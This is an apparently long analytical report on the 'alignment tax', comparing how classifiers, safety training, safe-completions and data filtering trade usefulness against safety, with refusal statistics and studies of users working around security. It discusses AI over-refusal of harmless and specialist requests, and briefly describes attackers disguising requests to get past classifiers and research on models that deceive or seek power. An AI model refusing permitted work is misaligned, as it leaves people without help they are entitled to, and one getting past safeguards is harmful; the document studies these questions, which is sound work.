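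Officials respond when the people harmed by a policy protest. In 1988 AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters because patients were dying while they waited for drugs. By 1992 the agency had a faster way to approve drugs for serious diseases, and a new law let it charge drug companies fees tied to targets for faster reviews. Those patients knew which drugs they were waiting for, but a programmer whose harmless request is blocked by a safeguard can't tell how many others have had the same problem. A regulator could make developers publish that number whenever they change a safeguard at the government's request.

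## How the alignment tax is defined and measured

Every definition of the alignment tax compares a safer system with a less safe version of it, but the definitions differ in which version they use and which losses they count. Somebody has to decide what to count before a regulator can make developers publish the losses a safeguard causes.

A good definition of the alignment tax should help someone decide whether to release a model. *Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) shows that a score can fail to settle the decision it is supposed to inform. In one example, the available scores predicted a material's formation energy, which indicates its stability, but the decision depended on its band gap, which affects how well it conducts electricity. Deciding from the stability scores alone gave the wrong answer for about 20% of materials. Measuring the band gap in the doubtful cases was worthwhile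 as long as each measurement cost less than about a fifth as much as a wrong decision.

### Benchmark scores before and after

The simplest definition of the alignment tax is the drop in a model's test scores after safety training. The classic example is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI's GPT-3, which had only learned to continue text, to follow instructions by using people's ratings of its answers. The largest model's score fell from 27.5 to 13.1 out of 100 on DROP, a reading test that often requires arithmetic, and from 78.1% to 74.3% on HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a passage.

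The researchers then mixed in some text of the kind GPT-3 was originally trained on. The HellaSwag score rose to 80.7%, above GPT-3's, but the DROP score recovered only to 15.2.

Yet raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. The tests mostly covered tasks like classification and question answering, which made up about 18% of OpenAI customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 essay, uses this kind of training as its main example of safety work that improves capability. But much of InstructGPT's appeal was that it followed instructions, which has little to do with preventing harm. Measuring how much a safeguard reduces capability requires comparing two systems that differ only in that safeguard.

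Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 come close, because they have the same weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anthropic published scores for both on a few tests:

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8, the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 95.5 | 95 | 88.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder repairs) | 80.3 | 80 | 69.2 |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 85.0 | 85.0 | 83.4 |
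| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 88.0 | 84.3 | 82.7 |

On Terminal-Bench, the safeguards switched 20.9% of attempts to Opus 4.8. If the other attempts went equally well for both versions, scores on the switched attempts fell by about 18 points on average. That is far more than the 5-point gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 on the whole test, perhaps because Opus 4.8 had to take over half-finished work.

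Most rows of Anthropic's summary give a score for only one version. Anthropic also left Fable 5 out of ProgramBench, in which a model rebuilds a program from its compiled form, because the classifiers block that task. The summary therefore lacks a comparison on at least one benchmark where the capability loss is nearly total.

Averages can also hide such losses. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, when the testers counted every refusal as a failure, Fable 5's score on Vals AI's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its score on graduate-level science questions fell by almost 38 points.

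### Performance, development and time

A test score also doesn't measure the work that went into the safer version or how long people had to wait for it. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), Jan Leike, who worked on InstructGPT, calls the loss of ability a performance tax, the cost of staff, computing and human ratings a development tax, and the extra wait a time-to-deployment tax. He roughly guessed that developing InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3, although its main training run used less than 2% as much computing. Aligning GPT-3 took about nine months, but by late 2022 OpenAI could reuse enough of the process to align a model in three.

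Leike also suggests expressing the performance tax as the extra computing the safer model needs to match the original. If it has to answer every question twice and keep the better answer, the tax is 100%. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks, the three extra attempts make the tax 30%. (Leike writes 40%, which counts the first attempt as well.) Companies can compare this figure with a price, and Leike thinks that even 10% could be too much in a competitive market. But the method doesn't work for blocked requests, because a virologist who sends the same question four times will probably get four refusals.

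*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also counts the complexity of a safety technique as a cost, though one that is harder to quantify. Developers are more likely to adopt a technique that fits their existing training process than one that needs new algorithms.

Leike's definition is the most useful of the general ones for a release decision because its three taxes fall on different people. Users lose performance, the developer pays for the work, and everyone waits. Fable 5's broad biology block imposed a heavy performance tax on biologists so that everyone else would not have to wait longer, a trade that a single total would not show.

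### A tax that changes with capability

The tax can also be drawn as a curve that shows how much a developer must spend on safety, relative to capability, as a technology becomes more powerful. For some dangers, the curve peaks and then falls. Once engineers had invented the lightning rod, for example, protecting a taller building cost little extra. In other areas, such as computer security, new abilities keep creating new weaknesses, so the spending never stops.

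Drawing the curve requires deciding how much risk is acceptable. Keeping the chance of a disaster below one in a million takes away more capability than keeping it below one in a thousand, so each level of risk has its own curve. A claim that safety reduces capability by 10% is incomplete unless it includes the remaining risk.

Nobody can draw these curves for AI with confidence, so a company can't rely on them to decide whether to release a model next month, but they are more useful for planning. If safety margins keep widening with each generation, as Fable 5's did, a company that budgets the same amount of safety work as it did for the last generation will be late with the next.

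### A high cost on a few actions

The tax also depends on how much of a system's work needs expensive checks. Suppose an action costs 100 times as much when several other models check each step. Checking every action this way would be prohibitively expensive, but checking only the riskiest 0.1% adds about 10% to the total cost (0.1% × 99). Fable 5's two-stage cybersecurity check works on the same principle.

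Leike makes a similar argument about using AI for safety research. If this research costs 1% as much as developing a new model, a 1,000% alignment tax raises its cost to only 11% of the development cost.

The calculation assumes that the developer can identify the risky 0.1%. The invented chatbot classifier from the first section flags about 0.5% of requests to catch 99 of the 100 harmful ones. Giving all the flagged requests the hundredfold treatment would add about 50% instead of 10%, and the harmful request the classifier missed would get no extra protection. A developer can rely on the 10% figure only after measuring how accurately it selects the risky actions.

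### Young's geometric theory

Robin Young, a computer scientist at Cambridge, proposes a mathematical definition in *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (2026). A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, and each list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that safety and each capability correspond to directions in this space. For example, moving the model's internal state in one direction would make the model safer, and moving it in another would make the model better at chemistry.

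Safety training shifts the internal state by a limited distance, B, because developers penalise changes that take the model too far from its original behaviour. The safety gain, ΔS, is the part of the shift that lies along the safety direction. The change in capability, ΔC, is the part that lies along the capability direction. If α is the angle between the two directions, the greatest possible safety gain for a given change in capability is:

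ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²)

This equation describes a Pareto frontier, the set of options where a developer can get more safety only by giving up capability, and the reverse. If the directions are at right angles, training can use the whole budget for safety without losing any capability. If the angle is 120 degrees and the budget is 1, the two goals partly conflict:

| Capability given up | Greatest safety gain |
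|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 |
| 0.10 | 0.91 |
| 0.25 | 0.96 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 |

The first 0.87 units of safety require no loss of capability, and the last 0.13 require giving up 0.5 units of it. Each further reduction in capability adds less safety, from about 0.05 units for the first 0.1 given up to less than 0.01 for the last 0.1.

Young defines the tax rate, τ, as the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto the capability directions. With a single capability, this is cos² α, or 0.25 in the example. The safety available without losing capability is B√(1 − τ), which gives the same 0.87.

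Squaring the cosine removes its sign, so angles of 60 degrees (cosine 0.5) and 120 degrees (cosine −0.5) both give a tax rate of 0.25. At 60 degrees, however, the greatest safety gain comes with an *increase* of 0.5 in capability. A developer who knew only the tax rate couldn't tell whether maximizing safety would raise or lower capability by half a unit. The hard case, in which capability falls almost one for one as safety rises, is an angle near 180 degrees. Young's own discussion runs into the sign problem when it places this case near zero, where the equation becomes ΔS = ΔC and the two rise together.

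The theory also distinguishes two causes of the tax. Some capabilities overlap with safety by accident, because a model has to fit many concepts into a limited number of dimensions. Under Young's assumptions, 100 unrelated capabilities in a space of 4,096 dimensions would add only about 0.024 to the tax rate, and less in a larger model. Other overlaps come from the task itself. Persuading people takes much the same skills as manipulating them, so a larger model wouldn't separate the two. Young suggests measuring the tax on each capability in models of different sizes to see whether it shrinks as models grow.

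Young's paper reports no experiments. Young mentions several earlier findings that fit the theory but doesn't count them as evidence, because many other theories would fit them too. The paper deals with average behaviour, not deliberate attacks. If its predictions hold, it could help a developer choose a training method, but it couldn't have helped Anthropic decide how to launch Fable 5, because a classifier blocks requests without changing the model's internal state.

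### Refusals of harmless questions

XSTest, one of the best-known over-refusal benchmarks, contains 250 safe prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process (stop a running program), and 200 unsafe ones. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) calculates over-refusal as the share of safe prompts for which another AI model classifies the response as a refusal.

The result depends heavily on the benchmark. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, gave 100 English prompts from each of three benchmarks to Gemma 3, Google's open-weight model. The model refused 15 from XSTest, one from OR-Bench and 22 from OR-Bench-Hard, which collects the most borderline cases. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found almost no relationship between models' XSTest scores and their scores on its own over-refusal test.

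*SSP-Bench* found that models that refuse more harmful prompts tend to refuse more harmless ones too, so an over-refusal score means little without the share of harmful prompts the model fails to refuse. For example, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive topics, but handled single harmful requests badly somewhat more often than recent Claude models had.

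*TRIDENT* (2025) gave models 2,000 ordinary questions in each of law, finance and medicine, and the general-purpose models wrongly rejected fewer than 1% of them. Few of these questions look dangerous, so the result is weak evidence of how often models would refuse a toxicologist's questions. Over-refusal benchmarks contain far more borderline questions than most people ask, so they can overstate how often models refuse a typical user.

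A developer can correct for this by weighting each rate by how common that kind of request is, as *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) does for harmful answers. If a model wrongly refuses 22% of borderline requests and these make up 1% of a chatbot's traffic, those refusals affect about 0.2% of all requests. For a security firm where a third of requests are borderline, the figure is about 7%. Only the developer, or a customer that keeps its own records, has the traffic data for this calculation.

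### How the cost differs by language

Counting refusals also misses answers that are merely less helpful. Yoon and colleagues therefore compared whole answers from four open-weight models with answers from copies modified to remove the internal direction that produces most refusals. They translated the prompts from the three benchmarks into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini judged which version's answer was more helpful.

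Their "safety cost" is roughly the percentage of comparisons that the modified copy won. A figure above 50 means the judge found the safety-trained version less helpful on balance. The last column includes only pairs of answers of similar length, in case the judge preferred longer ones.

| Model | English | Average of the other five | Difference | Difference at similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
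| Gemma 3 27B | 17.5 | 36.8 | +19.3 | +13.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 28.4 | 39.3 | +10.9 | +8.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.1 | 50.7 | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 57.4 | 47.1 | −10.3 | −5.9 |

According to the paper's abstract, speakers of other languages "consistently" face a higher alignment tax than English speakers, but this is clearly true of only two of the four models. Those two models' average scores are below 50 in every language, which means the judge usually preferred the safety-trained version. Speakers of other languages benefited less from it than English speakers did. The scores may be low because removing the refusal direction did other damage. Gemma's modified copy scored about four points lower on a general multilingual test.

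Still, safety training seems to cause much of the gap between languages. On ordinary requests that shouldn't trigger safety behaviour, the gap fell to 6.2 points for Gemma and disappeared for Qwen2.5.

Some of the loss would not show up in a count of refusals. For instance, both versions of Qwen2.5 gave sound advice on testing security cameras, but the modified copy's list was more complete and included a check of the link to the alarm system.

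Yoon and colleagues attribute Qwen3's lower alignment tax outside English to weaker protection. This fits the results in Korean, where the model gave unsafe answers to 10.2% of harmful prompts, compared with 6.7% in English, but not in Chinese, where the rate was only 3.5%. They also trained two copies of a small Qwen3 model on data that differed in only 20,000 examples, which were English safety examples for one copy and ordinary instructions for the other. The alignment tax was 57.9 in English and averaged 41.6 in four other languages, which suggests that it depends partly on the language of the safety training.

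A developer with mostly English-speaking users could easily miss a gap as large as Gemma's if it looked only at an average over all traffic.

### What a useful report would contain

A release decision needs at least five kinds of figures: scores with and without safeguards, false positives for each main group of users, misses, delay and computing cost. Anthropic has published something on all five, but with large gaps:

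| Needed | Closest figure from Anthropic | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Scores with and without safeguards | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on a few tests of coding and computer use | Both versions on most other tests |
| False positives by user group | Fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch | Rates for biologists, security testers and speakers of each language |
| Misses | An automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 | A figure for biology |
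| Delay | "Weeks or months" to refine the biology classifier | How long all the safety work held up the launch |
| Computing cost | About 1% for its newer classifiers | The cost of Fable 5's full set of safeguards |

The other two developers have also published parts of such a report. In 2025 Bowen and colleagues found that OpenAI had reported dangerous-capability tests of its o1 model both with and without safeguards. Google had reported only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5, and Anthropic had reported only results without them for Claude 3 and 3.5. Those models are old, and Google may have changed its practice since.

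OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *GPT-6 Astra: The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next*, counts refusals in dangerous-capability tests as correct answers. That makes sense for measuring how dangerous the model could be. If it answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and refuses 20, someone who got past the refusals might get up to 80 correct answers, while an honest user gets only 60. Vals AI's harsher score for Fable 5 counted refusals as failures, which reflects what the user gets. A report that gives the number of refusals lets readers calculate both scores.

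A single false-positive rate for all users may also mix groups that face different rules. According to OpenAI's *Safety Overview: GPT-6 Astra*, the company can make Astra refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. A useful report would give a separate rate for flagged users and estimate how many of them OpenAI flagged by mistake.

The figures would also need a date, because they can change quickly. Anthropic can retune Fable 5's classifiers at any time, which would make earlier scores outdated. In September 2026, OpenAI revised Astra's results on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, after finding that it had set up the test incorrectly.

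Outside testers can't always fill the gaps. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning test with secret questions, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the questions for 30 days. It offered to publish results if Anthropic let it run the test without handing over the questions.

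## What current mitigations cost, and whether better engineering can remove the choice

If engineers could make a model safe without making it less useful, nobody would have to decide how much usefulness to give up. Measurements of the main mitigations suggest that engineers have greatly reduced several of the losses in usefulness, but have done less for people whose honest work resembles an attack. Some researchers believe they are close to removing the tradeoff, a stronger claim than these measurements support. Sun and colleagues, for example, describe the training method they published in November 2026 as "effectively eliminating the safety tax".

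### Safeguard classifiers

Anthropic's classifiers have improved the most. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that screened for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody found a single method that got past it on all ten test questions. But it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable as a product.

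The researchers then gave the classifier a much longer list of harmless subjects, reset its thresholds and built it from a smaller model. With the same rules about weapons, the new version wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic and let fewer attacks through. Another version, which screened only for chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed by 23.7%. The system stopped over 95% of a set of automatically generated attacks with this version, and 14% without it.

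The 0.38-point figure is based on about 19 of 5,000 conversations, so chance could easily have shifted it by a tenth of a point. Because both new versions used the same method, much of the gap between 1.74% and 0.38 points probably comes from the narrower subject rather than better engineering.

The 2026 successor saves computing with the kind of two-stage check that Fable 5 later used for cybersecurity. Its detector reads internal activity that the model has to produce anyway, so it costs almost nothing, and it passes only the most suspicious 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. Cunningham and colleagues compared this design with three earlier ones:

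| Design | Computing cost (oldest = 100) | Queries refused | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on the question and the answer | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One check on both together | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Internal detector first, separate classifier if needed | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

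Anthropic compares the final 0.05% with the 0.38 points from 2025. But the oldest design in the table already refused only 0.073% of queries, so the redesign removed about a third of the refusals and more than 96% of the computing cost. The final version refuses slightly more than the two before it, a price most companies would gladly pay for an eightfold saving. (The last column rests on small numbers. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the oldest design and one in the newest.)

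Specialists are wrongly blocked much more often than these averages suggest. The 2025 classifier wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general knowledge exam, but 26% of graduate-level chemistry questions. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's limited ability rather than to a limit in principle. The 2026 paper reports that the internal detector flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so the part of the new design that uses the least compute may be the worst for scientists.

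An outside test suggests that mitigations can still improve a lot. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports how often three Claude models refused to screen biological sequences, some of which came from toxins. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 83% of the toxin sequences and 38% of the harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused almost as many toxin sequences, 76%, but only 7% of the harmless ones. On d′, which measures how well refusals separate harmful from harmless cases, Opus 4.8 scores about 2.2 and Sonnet 5 about 1.3. A biologist who switched from Sonnet 5 to Opus 4.8 would avoid most of the wrongful refusals and lose little protection.

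However, a developer can use a better classifier to block a wider range of requests, so an improvement doesn't always lead to fewer blocks. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a wide safety margin only five months after publishing the more efficient design.

### Safety training and lost reasoning

Unlike classifiers, safety training can damage the model's abilities. Huang, Hu and colleagues measured this in *Safety Tax* (2025) using s1.1, an open model that reasons step by step before answering. They trained it on two versions of a dataset of 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. In one version, the reasoning before every refusal was the same sentence, "I should not answer this question!" In the other, each refusal followed lengthy reasoning about why the model should refuse.

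| Version of the model | Average score on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers to harmful questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before it learned to reason | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| After it learned to reason | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| With curt refusals added | 32.5 | 0.8% |
| With reasoned refusals added | 56.3 | 30.8% |

Training on curt refusals made the model very safe but less capable than it was before it learned to reason. The training took only ten minutes on eight processors, so the computing required was trivial compared with the loss of ability. Training on reasoned refusals lowered capability by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the questions. On another model, LIMO, reasoned refusals lowered a science score by 8 points without making the model any safer.

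The result probably overstates how much capability commercial models lose. Huang and colleagues used only the simplest kind of training, in which the model copies examples, and didn't mix in any mathematics or science to preserve its other skills. The measure of harm is also crude. One of their examples of a harmful question asks for a Spanish swear word, and refusing to answer it prevents very little harm.

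Researchers have since tried many ways to avoid the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes some that use better training examples and others that change the training itself, for instance by freezing the parts of the model that matter most for reasoning. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, found that such methods reduce the loss, though a slight one usually remains.

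Sun and colleagues' method is one of the most recent. At each training step, it calculates how the model's weights should change to improve safety and how they should change to improve reasoning. If the two changes conflict, it removes the part of the safety change that would harm reasoning:

new safety change = g<sub>s</sub> − [min(0, g<sub>s</sub> · g<sub>r</sub>) / |g<sub>r</sub>|²] g<sub>r</sub>

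Here g<sub>s</sub> is the change that would improve safety and g<sub>r</sub> is the change that would improve reasoning. If the two don't conflict (g<sub>s</sub> · g<sub>r</sub> ≥ 0), the method leaves the safety change as it is. Suppose instead that a step would improve safety by 3 units and set reasoning back by 1. The method keeps the 3-unit improvement in safety and removes the part of the step that sets reasoning back. In Young's geometric picture, the method takes only the safety that is available without giving up any capability.

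The guarantee holds only approximately, because each step has a finite size and the errors can add up. Even so, the average score on tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge barely changed. It fell from 65.5 to 64.8 for a model with 7 billion parameters and rose from 73.4 to 73.8 for one with 14 billion. The rise is too small to mean much, since one more correct answer in a 30-question mathematics contest more than accounts for it. The 14-billion-parameter model's knowledge score fell by 3 points, and the largest model, with 671 billion parameters, fell from 86.6 to 85.3 on the same knowledge test.

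The new method removed most of the reasoning loss, so the claim to have eliminated the safety tax is roughly true of reasoning. It is clearly false of refusals, because the method protects only the skills in its reasoning data, and those don't include knowing when a suspicious-looking question is harmless. The 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% of harmless test questions before safety training and 47.7% after it. When Sun and colleagues added harmless questions to the training, the figure fell to 22.3%, while the average safety score slipped from 99 to 96. That refusal rate is much better than the older methods they tested achieved at similar levels of safety, but it is still nearly five times the original rate.

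### Partial answers and the negative tax

Older safety training teaches a model to either answer a question or refuse it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows the weakness of this with two questions that ask for the same information about setting off a firework charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3 answered the neutrally worded question in full and refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

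OpenAI's alternative, safe-completions, trains the model to help as much as the company's rules allow. The model can answer fully, give general guidance without the dangerous details, or refuse and suggest something else. During training, each answer is scored from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for safety, and the reward is the product of the two scores. A full answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.4 for safety gets a reward of 0.36, less than the 0.6 for a partial answer that scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. A blunt refusal gets very little reward because its helpfulness score is so low.

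To test the method, OpenAI trained two models that differed only in their safety training and compared them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, which could serve an honest or a harmful purpose, and about equally safe on the rest. Its safe answers were slightly more helpful on harmless and dual-use prompts. On malicious prompts, they were more helpful by over one point on a four-point scale. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the model was as safe as the other and about half a point more helpful.

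AI models graded those answers, but OpenAI also hired people to compare the two models' answers to 2,000 of the prompts, without telling them which model wrote which. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%, and rated the rest as ties.

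This is the best evidence for a negative alignment tax, the idea that safety work can make a product more useful. A customer who used to get a refusal now gets some help, and the company takes on no more risk. Even a developer that cared only about sales would want to adopt such a method.

However, OpenAI compared safe-completions with an older kind of safety training, not with a model that had none. The experiment shows that the newer training reduces capability less than the older kind, but not that it makes a model more capable than it would be without safety training. Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2025), in *QA-LIGN*, come closer to testing this because they started with a model that had no safeguards. They trained it against a checklist of 167 questions about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and its accuracy on three reasoning tests stayed the same or improved. But the model had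 only 8 billion parameters, and one of the tests was primary-school mathematics.

The largest gain in helpfulness was on malicious prompts, where much of the improvement comes from replacing a blunt refusal with an explanation or a safer suggestion. This does little for honest customers, although Yuan and colleagues note that their system labels some arguably dual-use prompts as malicious.

Safe-completions give some honest users less help. A professional who runs firework displays could get the full calculation from o3. GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with safe-completions, withheld the numbers and offered safety standards and a checklist for suppliers. OpenAI's automated helpfulness score would not reflect this loss if the grader judged o3's full answer unsafe, because the score covers only safe answers. The human reviewers compared every pair of answers, so their preference for safe-completions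 is stronger evidence than the score that most people gain.

### Filtering and adding training data

In the best-known test, filtering dangerous material out of the training data added less than 1% to the computation required, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents, and in one version a small classifier then decided which of those to keep. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents.

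The important word is "unrelated". In *Beyond Data Filtering*, the cost of removing biology landed on neighbouring subjects such as medicine and chemistry.

The models were also too weak to show how much capability a frontier model would lose through filtering, because they had little knowledge of advanced biology to lose. O'Brien and colleagues trained them only until the unfiltered one got half the answers right on a public multiple-choice test of risky biology. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% on the same test, so the researchers excluded easily guessed questions when they measured the effect of filtering. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) calls for studies of realistic filtering on frontier models, and adds that developers often don't publish how much data they filtered or how much computing it took.

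More precise filters could reduce the damage to neighbouring subjects. Dangerous knowledge often sits in a few sentences of a long, otherwise harmless document, so *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes words and fragments from the training data instead of whole documents. Training models large enough to have dangerous skills was too expensive, so as a test the experiments tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping the rest of biology.

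*DETER* (2026) uses the same stand-in but also trains the model against the unwanted subject. When this training targeted only medical words instead of whole medical documents, the model kept more of its biology knowledge, which helps honest users, but it could relearn medicine more easily, which weakens the protection.

Developers can also add text to the training data. *Alignment Pretraining* addresses a different danger, that a model might itself choose to deceive people or seek power. The researchers added invented documents about AI systems behaving well, making up about 1% of the training text. In test scenarios, the share of harmful choices fell from 45% to 9%.

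The average score on seven tests of ability fell from 49 to 45 when the documents were included throughout training, and to 47 when they were added only near the end. The paper calls this a minimal safety tax, but some scores fell further than the average. With the documents included throughout, the score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 66 to 55, and guessing would get about 50. The training was too expensive to repeat, so some of the difference may be chance.

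### Which costs have fallen

| Mitigation | Costs that have fallen | Costs that remain | Who tested it, and on what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Computing, and refusals of ordinary requests | Refusals in advanced chemistry and biology | Anthropic on its own commercial models, apart from *BioFirewall* |
| Safety training | Most of the loss in reasoning | Refusals of harmless questions that look suspicious | Mostly university researchers, on open models that are usually small |
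| Safe-completions | Refusals where a partial answer is enough | Details that some professionals need | OpenAI on its own models, with hired reviewers |
| Filtering data | Computing, and losses in unrelated subjects | Losses in neighbouring subjects | Outside researchers, on small models only |
| Adding data | Not yet clear | A few points of general ability | Outside researchers, on small models, with one run each |

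Developers have made the most progress on drawbacks that affect every customer, as one would expect of companies that measure refusals over all their traffic. If a company halved its wrongful blocks on chemists, the chemists would notice, but its overall refusal rate might hardly change.

### When attackers and defenders ask for the same thing

A more capable classifier could avoid many false positives, such as flagging a harmless graduate-level chemistry question because it contains alarming words. But if a security tester and a thief send the same sentence, a classifier whose only input is that sentence has to give both the same score.

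Suppose that 60 of the 100 harmful requests to the invented chatbot from the first section contain something that no honest user would write. The other 40 are identical to 50,000 requests that honest users send each month. A perfect classifier could block the 60 without blocking any honest ones. To block the other 40 as well, it would have to block those 50,000 honest requests, or 1,250 for each harmful one. Blocking half of these identical requests at random would stop about 20 harmful ones and 25,000 honest ones, which is the same ratio.

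The chatbot's current classifier catches 99 harmful requests and blocks 500,000 harmless ones. Better engineering could reduce the wrongful blocks to 50,000 while still catching all 99 harmful requests. Somebody would still have to decide whether catching the last 40 was worth blocking 50,000 harmless requests.

Over time, more attackers' requests would probably also be identical to honest users' requests. Yuan and colleagues describe attackers who present their requests as coursework or security research. As classifiers get better at spotting suspicious wording, attackers have more reason to write like honest users.

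Partial answers help when the honest user needs less detail than the attacker. Someone who wants to know how a virus spreads doesn't need laboratory instructions, so a safe-completion can fully answer their question. But a vaccine researcher may need the same instructions as an attacker, and then the model must either give them to both or withhold them from both.

A classifier can also assess several requests together. Someone who asks how to break into a server and then how to hide the stolen money reveals a lot about their purpose. But a professional tester's whole conversation may look exactly like a break-in, because the tester's job is to imitate one. Distinguishing the two then requires information from outside the conversation, such as the identity checks in a trusted access scheme.

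Engineering can make it easier to act on that information. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could filter dual-use knowledge out of a model and let only trusted users connect it to a database that contains the missing facts. Their filtered models could use such facts well when given them. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* describes a way to confine the knowledge to a small part of the model during training. The developer can then remove that part from the public version and keep a complete version for vetted researchers. With either method, most people would get a safer model and specialists would lose much less capability, but somebody would still have to decide who counts as a specialist.

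## What people do when security gets in their way

A researcher who doesn't qualify as a specialist still has work to do, and may look for a way around the safeguard. Saltzer and Schroeder recognised this problem in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). The last of their eight principles for protecting data, psychological acceptability, is that a protection should be so easy to use that people apply it correctly "routinely and automatically". It should also match how they think about what they are protecting, because people make mistakes when they have to translate a simple aim into unfamiliar commands.

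Another of the eight principles, "fail-safe defaults", is in tension with this one. It says a system should refuse access unless it has a reason to grant it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* argues that this is safer because people notice a mistaken refusal sooner than a mistaken grant. Anthropic's wide safety margin for Fable 5 rests on similar reasoning. But the argument works only if people who are wrongly refused complain. If they quietly find a workaround instead, nobody learns about the mistake, and the protection may be lost too.

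### Passwords and the compliance budget

Much of the early evidence comes from studies of passwords. *Users Are Not the Enemy* (1999), by Anne Adams and Angela Sasse, drew on 139 questionnaires and 30 interviews about passwords at work. Most employees cared about security, but they had more passwords than they could manage, and rules that didn't fit their jobs led them into insecure habits.

Little had changed ten years later, when Inglesant and Sasse studied 32 staff at a university and a financial company for *The True Cost of Unusable Password Policies*. They asked the staff to keep a diary of every password they used for a week, then interviewed them. The university required a new password every four months, different from the previous 12. The financial company required one every 90 days. Apart from 40 passwords with enforced changes, participants changed only 10 of their 144 different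 passwords more than once a year, and five of those only because they kept forgetting them. Twelve of the 32 worked in the financial company's security team, so ignorance can't fully explain this.

After interviewing 17 employees of two large companies, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham proposed in *The Compliance Budget* (2008) that employees weigh the effort of following a security rule against the benefit to themselves and to the company. The effort adds up, and employees stop complying once it reaches a certain total.

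Suppose an office worker will put up with ten minutes of security a day, and already spends four minutes logging in and five encrypting files. If the company adds a three-minute form for visitors, the worker may stop encrypting files. The form would then make the company less secure, even if it does some good by itself.

*Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides on this research, adds that the perceived load matters more than the measured load. The slides also list longer-term effects on a business, such as employees refusing a company laptop or leaving the organisation.

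Seventeen interviews can suggest that such a limit exists, but not how high it is. If nobody measures the limit in advance, any lapse can be attributed to it afterwards. There is more evidence for the underlying conflict. *Comply or die is dead*, an analysis of interviews with 126 employees, also found that people saw security as conflicting with productive work.

When Inglesant and Sasse did their study, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) still recommended regular password changes. In 2017 its Digital Identity Guidelines advised organisations to stop requiring them, and the 2025 edition prohibits organisations that follow the guidelines from doing so. NIST explained that people choose weaker passwords when they expect to change them soon, and often just increase a number in the old one. An attacker who has stolen the old password can then easily guess the new one,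 such as "Autumn8" after "Autumn7".

NIST still requires people to change a password when there is evidence that someone has stolen it. Now only people whose accounts are at risk have to make the effort, and everyone else can use their patience for something more useful.

### What a minute a day costs

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, thinks people are often right to ignore security advice. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, considers the advice to read web addresses carefully, which protects against phishing (fake websites that collect passwords). He values an hour of a user's time at $14.50, twice the US minimum wage:

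| | Calculation | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a minute a day | 180 million US adults online × 6.1 hours × $14.50 | $15.9 billion |
| Money lost to phishing | Herley's earlier estimate | $60 million |
| Time victims spend sorting it out | 0.37% of users × 10 hours × $14.50 | $96 million |

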